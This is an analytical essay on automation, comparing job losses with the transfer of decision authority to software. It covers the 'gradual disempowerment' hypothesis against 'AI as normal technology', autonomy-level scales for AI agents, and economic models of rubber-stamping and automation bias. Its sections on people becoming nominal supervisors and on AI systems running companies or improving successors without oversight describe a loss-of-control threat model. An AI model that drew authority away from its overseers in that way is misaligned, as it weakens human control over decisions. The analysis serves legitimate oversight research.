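# Losing Jobs and Losing Control: Labor Displacement and Decision Authority in Heavily Automated Sectors

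## Losing work to machines and losing decisions to them

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Public debate about it mostly concerns which occupations will shrink, what will happen to wages, and how displaced workers will earn a living. But automation also changes who makes decisions. Software now places orders on stock exchanges, removes posts from social networks, picks audiences for advertisements, and writes code in AI laboratories. In all of these sectors, people have handed over some decisions along with the tasks. A sector's job losses and its people's loss of control over decisions can move in opposite directions.

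People can lose jobs to machines while keeping control of decisions, or keep their jobs while losing that control. Consider two imaginary insurance offices. In the deciding office, software reads incoming claims, finds the policy documents, estimates damage from photographs and drafts the letters. The staff has shrunk from forty to ten. Those ten choose which claims to pay, override the software's estimate when they think it is wrong, and change the guidelines if they want to treat flood victims more generously. In the signing office, all forty people still have their jobs. The software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and an examiner has ninety seconds to approve or object. Anyone who objects must write a justification and falls behind quota, so nearly every recommendation goes through. Labor statistics would show thirty jobs lost in the deciding office and none in the signing office,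 even though customers would get a person's judgment only in the deciding office.

### The basic terms

Task substitution means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, regardless of who decides what to do and why. It is common in both offices. Decision authority is effective control over a choice, as distinct from carrying the choice out. Economists separate formal from real authority because a right to decide gives little control if its holder cannot use it. The examiner with ninety seconds is a nominal supervisor, a person who has the right to overrule a system but lacks the time, information or incentive to do so.

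Authority can also be divided. People can set goals, set rules, decide single cases or override a decision, and they can lose one of these powers while keeping the others. Kaufman (2026) gives an everyday example in *Teleoperated Humans*. He types a destination into his GPS, the GPS works out the route, and he steers, brakes and watches for pedestrians. He keeps the goal and all of the physical work, and gives up what he calls the strategy. Kaufman expects much more of this soon, with computers telling people what to do in jobs that involve no computer today, because many things that are hard for robots are easy for people. A private driver can ignore the GPS with almost no consequences, so it may be fairer to say that he delegates the route and can take it back. A courier whose employer penalizes every detour makes the same movements at the wheel but is less free to override the GPS.

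Skill is also easy to confuse with authority. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks to show that automation's effect on jobs and pay depends on which tasks the machines take, as well as on how many. If machines take an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, less expert workers drop out and wages rise. If machines take the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, and their arrival tends to hold wages down. But the expertise a job demands doesn't determine who makes the decisions, since a highly expert, well-paid clerk may spend the day applying rules that somebody else wrote and that software enforces.

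### Four combinations of jobs and authority

If employment can rise or fall, and people can keep their authority or lose it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | People keep decision authority | People lose decision authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Employment holds or rises** | A hospital uses AI to read more scans and hires more radiologists, who make the diagnoses | A courier company hires more drivers, and software fixes every route, stop and break |
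| **Employment falls** | The deciding office: ten people, who choose | The signing office after its managers lay off most of the examiners |

Employment figures show which row of this table a workplace belongs in, but not which column, so a reader who looks only at jobs sees two outcomes instead of four. That reader will worry about the deciding office, where the remaining staff are firmly in charge, and feel reassured by the courier company.

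The examiners in the signing office had stopped affecting decisions long before managers dismissed them, which is why the dismissals did not change what happened to the claims. In a case like this, people lose their jobs after authority has moved to the machines, perhaps years after, and employment data would show the change only once it was complete.

Real cases show how little we can learn from the rows. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan at a machine learning conference, collects several. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. Employment in radiology has since grown, and radiologists have taken up AI with enthusiasm. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. These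 cases are good reasons to distrust simple forecasts of job loss, though they don't show whose reading prevails when a radiologist and an algorithm disagree.

"People" in the table is also a simplification. The power to decide claims may pass from examiners, whose job title suggests they hold it, to a manager who adjusts the software's thresholds or to the company that sold the software. In either case, a person may still be in charge.

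### The argument that influence will shrink

How worrying the right-hand column is depends partly on what human work has done for people besides paying them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think it has done a great deal. Their hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation in it. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or even wanting it, because companies, governments and individuals following ordinary incentives would be enough.

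The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people can live with. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important and easier to overlook, is that these systems depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate its citizens and to avoid provoking them too far. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

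If AI does the work, institutions no longer depend on people to do it. People's ability to steer those institutions deliberately also weakens, because a strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a boycott has little force when the boycotters have little money. Redistribution would solve the income problem but, on this account, it would leave citizens dependent on payments from a state that draws its revenue from AI profits and no longer depends on them.

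Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. These governments live on oil or similar income, so they need their citizens' taxes less and can be less responsive. This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size, because oil states still need human soldiers and administrators, and nobody has observed a state that needed neither.

What Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment is the version of the hypothesis most relevant to the four combinations. In this scenario, GDP grows quickly and people stay wealthy in absolute terms, through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. Meanwhile, labor's share of income drifts toward zero, AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and people become less able to direct resources toward their own ends. (In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities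 in an economy that looks rich.) Elections would continue, but legislators would in effect become nominal supervisors, turning to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is.

On this view, the usual signs of economic health give no warning. Wages may not give one either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. The model illustrates this possibility but is not empirical evidence for it.

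This argument involves two mechanisms. In the first, people lose their jobs, then their leverage, and then their influence. In the second, competition pushes all companies to delegate decisions, whether or not they cut staff, because close human oversight makes a company slower and costlier than rivals without it. The second mechanism is enough to produce the signing office.

### The argument that people will stay in control

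Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect something different. They set out their position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Their term "normal" also covers electricity and the internet, so it leaves room for enormous effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

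They call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", which combines a forecast with a recommendation. In a future where AI is far more advanced than in 2025, they expect that "control is primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The phrase "and organizations" also leaves open who within an organization has control. An insurance company may control its claims software while its examiners sign whatever appears on the screen, and the forecast would still be correct.

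The case that people will keep control rests largely on what work consists of. In his keynote, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing it (coding and debugging), and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the product well enough to answer for it. AI shrinks execution, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, but deciding and delivering remain and may even expand. He compares the worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, he predicts that most tasks in the future will be about specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

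Reliability is another reason. His team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes whether a system succeeds consistently on the same task, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an AI agent can be general-purpose, automated or fit for high stakes, but only two of the three at once. This limit explains why people are still needed, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to stay in charge after reliability improves, as he hopes it will.

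The other main strand is pace. Factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity, and Narayanan expects the reorganization of work around AI to take decades too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeat this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they argue that AI is transformative but that the pace of human and organizational change limits the speed of its effects more than its capabilities do. They add that institutions are a source of stability and need serious reform. Their four theses concern pace, institutions and defenses against risk, and none is a forecast that people will keep control.

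In any case, the pace of change can't settle whether people will keep their authority over decisions. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual impact does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and that disempowerment can be gradual too. Slow change gives people time to protect their authority, but they could also give it away during that time.

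A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. Whatever her title, such an executive's authority depends on whether she could tell a bad recommendation from a good one and would dare to refuse it.

Narayanan says in the keynote that control is not guaranteed, and that people will gradually give it up if they use AI agents as black boxes. In a September 2026 post, he argues that people do not need to check every task, as long as the whole process has enough points of oversight and people invest in understanding what the systems do. He thinks this balance could break if AI systems improved their successors in a closed loop.

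The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent disempowerment. Narayanan similarly calls AI systems that own and run companies "already dystopian" whether or not they are aligned. They disagree about competition. Kulveit and colleagues hold that those who resist the pressure to delegate will eventually lose out to those who don't, and that laws requiring human oversight are mostly temporary fixes. Narayanan thinks policy and politics can counter this pressure. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) add that full automation is only one direction the technology could take, and that the current emphasis on it comes partly from economic incentives and partly from the culture of computer science.

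### Evidence that would favor each side

Growth in GDP and consumption fits both expectations, since relative disempowerment includes such growth. Growth in supervisory work also fits both. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. New supervisors with the same job title could be in the position of either Narayanan's crane operator or the examiner with ninety seconds.

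Disagreements between people and systems are more informative. The "normal technology" position would gain support if supervisors regularly caught and reversed bad recommendations, if staff could change a system's goals and see its behavior change, and if companies that paid for this oversight stayed competitive with companies that didn't. Gradual disempowerment would gain support if people kept approving even poor recommendations almost automatically, and if companies that kept people in charge steadily lost business to rivals that had stopped doing so.

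Evidence from inside companies can test only part of the hypothesis, because Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about whole societies. A small group of managers might control their AI systems very well and need nobody else, and everyone outside the group would still have lost influence. Testing that part of the hypothesis would require finding out whether governments become less attentive to citizens as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. No country's revenue has yet shifted enough to show this either way.

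Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. Both measures would help, but a high figure doesn't by itself show that people have lost control, because software may settle a million cases under rules that people wrote, understand and revise every month. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence as an open research question.

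Both sides expect slow change, so finding that people are mostly in control in 2026 is weak evidence against disempowerment. Sectors that handed decisions to software long ago provide better evidence, because any shift in authority would have had time to show.

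## Classifying automation by what is done and by who decides

To find out where authority went in sectors that automated early, we need a way to record who decides what. Economists and engineers have classified automation for decades, but mostly for other purposes. Economists recorded which tasks machines do because they wanted to explain wages and employment. Engineers, who wanted to design vehicles and control rooms, recorded how a person and a computer share a decision. People who write about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, have borrowed mainly from the engineers.

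### The economists' task model

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do routine tasks, those a machine can complete by following explicit programmed rules, such as much of bookkeeping and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They called a task nonroutine if nobody understood its rules well enough to program them. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check. Machines can now do both, so the boundary has moved a long way since 2003.

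In the formal version, output $Q$ depends on routine labor $L_R$, nonroutine labor $L_N$ and computer capital $C$:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Routine labor and computers appear as a sum because they can do the same work. A routine worker therefore can't earn more per unit of work than a computer would cost to do it. When the price of computing falls, firms buy more of it, the routine wage falls too, and nonroutine workers become more productive because they have more routine input to work with. If $\beta$ is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the nonroutine wage. Workers who are good enough at nonroutine tasks switch to them.

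US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account fairly well. From the 1970s, the economy used less routine and more nonroutine labor, and the change was concentrated in industries that were computerizing quickly. Autor and colleagues estimate that the model explains 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

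Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later extended the approach from two kinds of task to a continuous range. Technology determines which tasks a machine could do, and firms assign each of those to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital, while the invention of new tasks can replace some of the work that labor loses.

The only decision-maker in these models is a firm that minimizes its costs. The equation has no term for who chose what to produce, who wrote the explicit rules, or who could stop the machine. Suppose a clerk in 1965 approves loans by applying a manual line by line, and a computer then takes over that work. A task has moved from labor to capital, but hardly any authority has moved, because the clerk never had a say in the manual. If the bank's directors later let software choose how much risk the bank should take, in the model this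 would again be one task moving to capital, even though much more authority would have moved.

Even if deciding counts as a task, as managing other people does in Autor and colleagues' model, the model treats a decision as one more input with a price. It therefore can't distinguish between two firms with identical inputs, even if the staff choose the goals in one and only carry them out in the other. Exposure indices, which score how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, don't capture this difference either.

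### The engineers' scales

The best-known engineering scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. It has ten levels, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints in their widely cited form. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help.
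2. It lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person agrees.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it chooses to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

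Unlike the task model, this scale is about deciding, but its single number combines several things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice. If the person does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. All ten levels describe one decision at a time, and none specifies who gave the computer its objective.

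*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with separate levels of automation for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A medical system might collect and interpret test results automatically but leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor. On a single scale that system could look barely automated, although the doctor sees only what the software has collected and interpreted.

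Some specialists in how people work with machines criticize even the refined model. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should study real operating environments more and artificial ones less. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

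Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has a more basic objection, which is that on a single scale every step toward automation is a step away from human control. He replaces the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers can often achieve a lot of both. For example, an elevator or a digital camera automates nearly everything, yet its users feel that they are operating it and get what they want from it. An airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for human control, while a piano leaves almost everything to the player.

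Each axis also has its own kind of failure. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated flight-control system that the manual didn't describe and that pilots weren't trained to override. Too much human control can also kill people, so some trains have systems that prevent the driver from speeding around a curve. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, calls these failures over-automation and over-control.

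The examples show that high automation and high human control can coexist, but not how often they do in a workplace, where the person using the machine seldom owns it. Even in the elevator, several people share "human control". The passenger picks a floor, the building's manager decides which floors are open at night, and a technician can shut the elevator down.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

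Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, edits its output, takes over at any time |
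| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies missing information and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels of autonomy with a single agent, whose model and tools stay the same, and a single request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, revises it after the user's comments and asks which areas to explore further. At level 4, it shows the plan without asking for comments, picks the datasets itself and stops only when it needs something from the user, such as a password. Because the user's control shrinks at each step while the agent's capability stays the same, they conclude that autonomy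 is a design decision, separate from capability.

The proposed autonomy test blurs that separation a little. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed determines the agent's autonomy level. A weak agent that fails alone because it lacks ability could therefore get the same level as a strong agent that fails alone because its designers made it wait for approval.

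Feng and colleagues define the "user" on this scale as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so a level 4 agent may be waiting for another agent's approval.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses Feng's levels to help sort companies' own agents by risk. Terms still vary between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one with "AI as a consultant" at level 2, whereas the consultant on Feng's scale is the user. Even schemes that begin with authority tend to reduce it to a single number. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives five levels from four dimensions of authority and maps those levels onto ranges of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

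In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. The level scales tend to merge the two. They find discrete levels too coarse and too dependent on the judgment of whoever assigns them, so they compute a continuous score from how much an agent delegates to, consults and collaborates with its user. They tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and hurt those near the customer, which supports the view that autonomy and capability are different.

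In this scheme, as an agent gains autonomy, it takes over execution first, then forming tasks, then breaking goals into smaller ones, and finally interpreting the goal itself. A person still owns the goal at every level. This is a premise that the simulation did not test, and ownership may mean little at the highest levels of autonomy. A manager who tells an agent to "keep customers happy" still owns the goal, but if the agent works out what happiness consists of and how much money it is worth, it has made most of the choices that a goal is supposed to settle.

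### A survey on execution, collaboration and leadership

If automation and control were opposite ends of one scale, people who want AI to do more of a task would want less involvement in it themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before, conducted between April and July 2026. The survey used 45 short descriptions of tasks an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen task per area, which produced 2,601 ratings.

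For each task, respondents said how much of the work they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it (execution), how much a person and the AI would need to collaborate, and how much the AI should lead in a joint team (leadership). On a scale from 0 to 4, the average desire for automation ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel.

The main result comes from a regression that adjusts for trust, privacy concerns, expected savings, personal characteristics and other factors. Each extra point of desired AI leadership was associated with 0.20 more points of desired automation (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.26). The corresponding figure for desired collaboration was 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trust in the AI had the largest coefficient, at 0.47. Wheeler and colleagues infer that collaboration and automation are not opposite ends of one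 continuum, and that delegation has at least three dimensions: execution, collaboration and leadership.

I would lean on this only lightly.

The collaboration question was about how much collaboration a task would *need* to succeed, and a person can think a task needs close collaboration without wanting to provide it. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary agents.

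Wheeler and colleagues add a further dimension, authority, which is whether consequential actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override. The survey had no rating question about authority, so the evidence comes from written answers, which only respondents who wanted at least some automation gave. About 66% of the usable answers asked the AI to assist or work alongside the person, 48% asked it to do the task itself, and 26% did both. One respondent wanted an agent to act on its own but submit major changes for approval. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, a smaller share than the paper's emphasis on "bounded autonomy" suggests. Some respondents may have assumed they would stay in charge and seen no need to say so.

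### Four kinds of decision

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, come closest to what a comparison of sectors needs. For any piece of research, they record separately the activity, the actor who performs it and the authority over it. They also tie authority to particular actions, so an AI agent acting as critic may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it, and three different parties may hold the rights to propose a hypothesis, authorize the experiment and halt it. They name eight such actions, from proposing to escalating, and tracing them all through a stock exchange or an advertising platform would take a lot of work.

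The four powers introduced earlier form a shorter list that is easier to apply across sectors. Setting goals means choosing which outcomes count as success and how to trade them off against each other. Setting rules means choosing instructions that apply to many cases, such as a credit cutoff or a definition of hate speech. Deciding single cases means determining what happens to a particular applicant or post. Overriding means stopping or reversing a result, or switching off the system that produces it.

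Each kind has a basis in the older schemes. The engineers' scales mostly cover single cases and vetoes, and Trumpler and colleagues separate owning goals from pursuing them. In the task model, routine tasks follow explicit rules, but the model leaves out who writes them.

The list is a working synthesis. It does not appear in this form in any of these sources, and nobody has tested it as a measuring instrument. The boundaries between its entries are also blurry. A limit on loan losses is a rule to the directors who impose it but can feel like a goal to the department that has to meet it. If a rule is detailed enough to leave nothing to decide in individual cases, whoever writes it also decides those cases. The list has no separate entry for gathering and analysing information, so these have to count as influence on whichever decision they feed.

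### One loan application under every scheme

The directors of a hypothetical bank want more lending, with annual losses below 3%. Its risk team has set a rule that the bank refuses any applicant whose estimated chance of default is above 6%. Software collects an applicant's financial records, estimates a 7% chance of default and recommends refusal. A loan officer must confirm the refusal before the software sends the letter, but she can approve the loan instead if she gives a reason. The head of risk can switch the software off.

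The last column of the table shows what each scheme would register if the bank let the software choose the cutoff as well.

| Scheme | Classification of the refusal | If software also chose the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Collecting records, estimating risk and sending the letter belong to capital; confirming belongs to labor | One more task moves to capital |
| Ten levels | Level 5: the computer acts if the officer agrees | Still level 5 |
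| Four functions | High automation of gathering, analysis and action; medium for selection | Same ratings |
| Automation and human control | High automation; control depends on which people count | Less control, if the risk team counts |
| User's role | Level 4, with the officer as approver | Still level 4 |
| Authority and autonomy | The software may recommend but not decide, and works alone until it has a recommendation | More authority |
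| Execution, collaboration, leadership and authority | AI does most of the work and leads; little collaboration; the officer has final authority | Perhaps more AI leadership |
| Four kinds of decision | Directors set the goal, the risk team sets the rule, the officer decides the case, and the officer and the head of risk can override | Rules pass from the risk team to the software |

The schemes differ most in how they treat the cutoff. If the risk team raised it from 6% to 8%, the software would recommend approving this applicant, and she would probably get her loan, even though the officer's role would not have changed. The ten levels and the user roles give the same score whether people or software moved the cutoff, because both scales cover only the exchange between the system and the person using it.

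The level on the user-role scale also depends on who counts as the user. If the officer is the user, the process is at level 4. But if the applicant starts the process on the bank's website, she makes the initial request, so she is the user by Feng's definition. She can upload a missing payslip and wait, which puts her near level 5, though she lacks the off-switch that a level 5 user has.

The schemes would also diverge if the bank stopped asking officers to confirm small loans but gave every refused applicant the right to have an officer reconsider the case from scratch. The ten-level score would rise from 5 to 7, because the software would act first and inform people afterwards. On the four-part list, the software would take over decisions on single cases, while the power to override would grow because applicants could invoke it. Which arrangement gives applicants more human judgment would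 depend on how many appeal and how carefully officers used to read the files.

No scheme in the table answers that last question, because the officer's entry in each is the same whether she studies every application or confirms three hundred refusals in a morning.

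## Why a person with the right to decide may not decide

A loan officer who confirms three hundred refusals in a morning may be careless, but she may also be responding sensibly to her position. Economists explained why in the 1990s with a theory about bosses and subordinates that did not involve machines.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask when someone with formal authority, the right to decide, also has real authority over the outcome. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Shareholders, boards and executives could all reject a proposal, but they often know too little to do so with confidence.

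### How an uninformed boss loses control

The model has two people: a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. The projects all look the same until somebody investigates. Doing nothing earns both people zero, and at least one project would turn out so badly that neither would choose blindly.

The principal investigates and, with probability $E$, learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent also investigates and learns either everything, with probability $e$, or nothing. The principal's best project earns her $B$. The agent's favorite project earns the principal $aB$ on average, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests align.

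If the principal is informed, she picks her best project and gets $B$, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favorite, she approves it, and she gets $aB$ on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,a\,B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is what it costs her, in time and effort, to become informed.

The principal approves the agent's proposal because it earns her $aB$ on average, while refusing earns her zero and picking another project herself risks the bad one. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. It gives the agent real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, even though she could overrule him at any time. The result depends on his proposals being better for her than no project. If one of the plausible projects would lose her money, she should withhold approval until he shows her evidence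 that rules it out.

The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. Raising $E$ gains her $(1-ea)B$ per unit, the gap between her best project and what she can expect if she leaves the choice to the agent. If he always finds a project and $a$ is 0.9, investigating can gain her at most a tenth of $B$. She therefore investigates less when the agent is good, which gives him more control.

A manager with many subordinates has to divide her attention, so she is less likely to be informed about any one of them. Aghion and Tirole find that firms nevertheless do best with somewhat overloaded managers, because subordinates work harder at finding projects when they don't expect their manager to overrule them.

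Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the principal can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and the product will be obsolete by a fixed date. Every week of investigation costs her a week of sales, so the closer that date is, the sooner she gives up and approves. If $a$ is high enough, she approves without looking at all.

A boss may approve a subordinate's project even when she knows she would prefer another, because the matter is minor and she wants a reputation for leaving people alone. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she keeps control and has the information to step in whenever she likes.

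### The same model with a machine as the agent

Suppose software now makes the recommendations and a reviewer has the right to change any of them. She needs 5 minutes to judge a case properly and works 480 minutes a day, so she can judge 96 cases a day. If 400 cases arrive each day, $E$ is 96/400, or 0.24. If 4,000 arrive, it is 0.024. The software always has a recommendation, so $e$ is 1. The last two columns show the average value of a decision as a fraction of $B$, leaving out the cost of her time, for software that matches the organization's aims well ($a$ = 0.9) or poorly ($a$ = 0.5).

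| Cases per day | $E$ | Share the software decides in effect | Value if $a$ = 0.9 | Value if $a$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.24 | 76% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 0.024 | 97.6% | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The reviewer's formal right to decide is the same in every row. When the caseload rises from 400 to 4,000, the share of cases she really decides falls to a tenth of what it was. But if the software is good, the average decision loses only about 2% of its value, so a manager who looks only at results would hardly notice the change.

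The example treats being informed as all or nothing. If the reviewer spread her day evenly over 4,000 cases, she would have about seven seconds for each, which would probably leave her uninformed about all of them. She would do better to read 96 properly, especially if she could find the ones the software most likely got wrong. If she relies on the software to flag low-confidence cases, errors it made with high confidence will go through without her reading them.

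People can also rubber-stamp decisions when no AI is involved. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection, which are rulings against people who did not respond to the lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students who rechecked 188 granted cases for the study took about 14 minutes per case and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum. The debt buyer is in the agent's position here, since it makes the proposal and its aims differ from the court's. Defendants could supply some of the missing information, but they respond in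 only 6% of the court's debt collection cases.

Replacing a human agent with software changes the model in two ways. Software doesn't try harder when nobody overrules it, so the benefit that Aghion and Tirole found in overload mostly disappears. It also has no career or comforts of its own to pursue, so if $a$ is below 1, the more likely reasons are that someone gave it the wrong objective or that its data leave out important facts.

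### Why a firm may leave the decision with a person

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), the principal is a firm whose AI sometimes finds the option the firm likes best, at no extra cost. A human employee can also investigate, but this takes effort, and she prefers an option that is worth only $aB$ to the firm. The firm chooses in advance whether she or the AI makes the final decision.

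Whenever the AI has an answer, that answer is better for the firm than the employee's. But an employee who expects the AI to decide has less reason to investigate, and Athey and colleagues warn that she may "fall asleep at the wheel". If the AI then finds no answer, she is less likely to have one.

A numerical example shows how this can outweigh the AI's advantage. Suppose the AI finds an answer half the time and the employee's favorite is worth 0.9$B$ to the firm. Her favorite is worth 1 to her, the firm's favorite is worth 0.5 to her, and becoming informed with probability $e$ subtracts $e^2/2$ from her gain. In Athey and colleagues' equations, she then becomes informed with probability 0.75 if she has the final word and 0.5 if the AI does. The firm earns 0.80$B$ when she decides and 0.725$B$ when the AI decides, so it should leave the decision with her, even though it would prefer the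 AI's choice to hers in any single case. If her favorite were worth only 0.6$B$ to the firm, the AI should decide, because the firm would earn 0.65$B$ with the AI deciding and 0.575$B$ with her deciding.

Athey and colleagues also show that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available, because people pay more attention when they can't count on the machine. These results are theoretical, with no data on real firms. The argument also assumes that people can investigate more when they are given responsibility. The reviewer with 4,000 cases can't, so giving her the final word would hardly make her more careful.

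### Authority over the menu

In both models, an informed person knows about every option. In practice, she may see only the options that a system has selected. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the menu and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. For example, a hospital manager may be well informed about the three suppliers on her screen but know nothing about nine others that the software left out, however long she studies the screen.

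Park adds that companies usually rent such systems from vendors, and that the vendors' training limits what the systems will recommend. In one experiment, Park gave AI models 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, and tried to shift their recommendations by changing the circumstances. An open model became much harder to shift after its developer gave it alignment training, which teaches values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The experiment did not involve any managers, so it doesn't test whether controlling the menu of options gives a system real authority.

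### When people ignore what they know

The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model approves a recommendation because she lacks the information to judge it. People also approve recommendations they have reason to object to. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, when they act on a wrong recommendation. They also describe the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore its good advice.

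Researchers can tell automation bias apart from ignorance by asking for a person's own judgment before showing them wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure based on how often people abandon a correct judgment.

Even a little extra effort seems to discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, and also if they had a favorable attitude toward AI. The effect of time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes from conflicting earlier results that it may depend on the task. In an experiment reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate,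 and showing them visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

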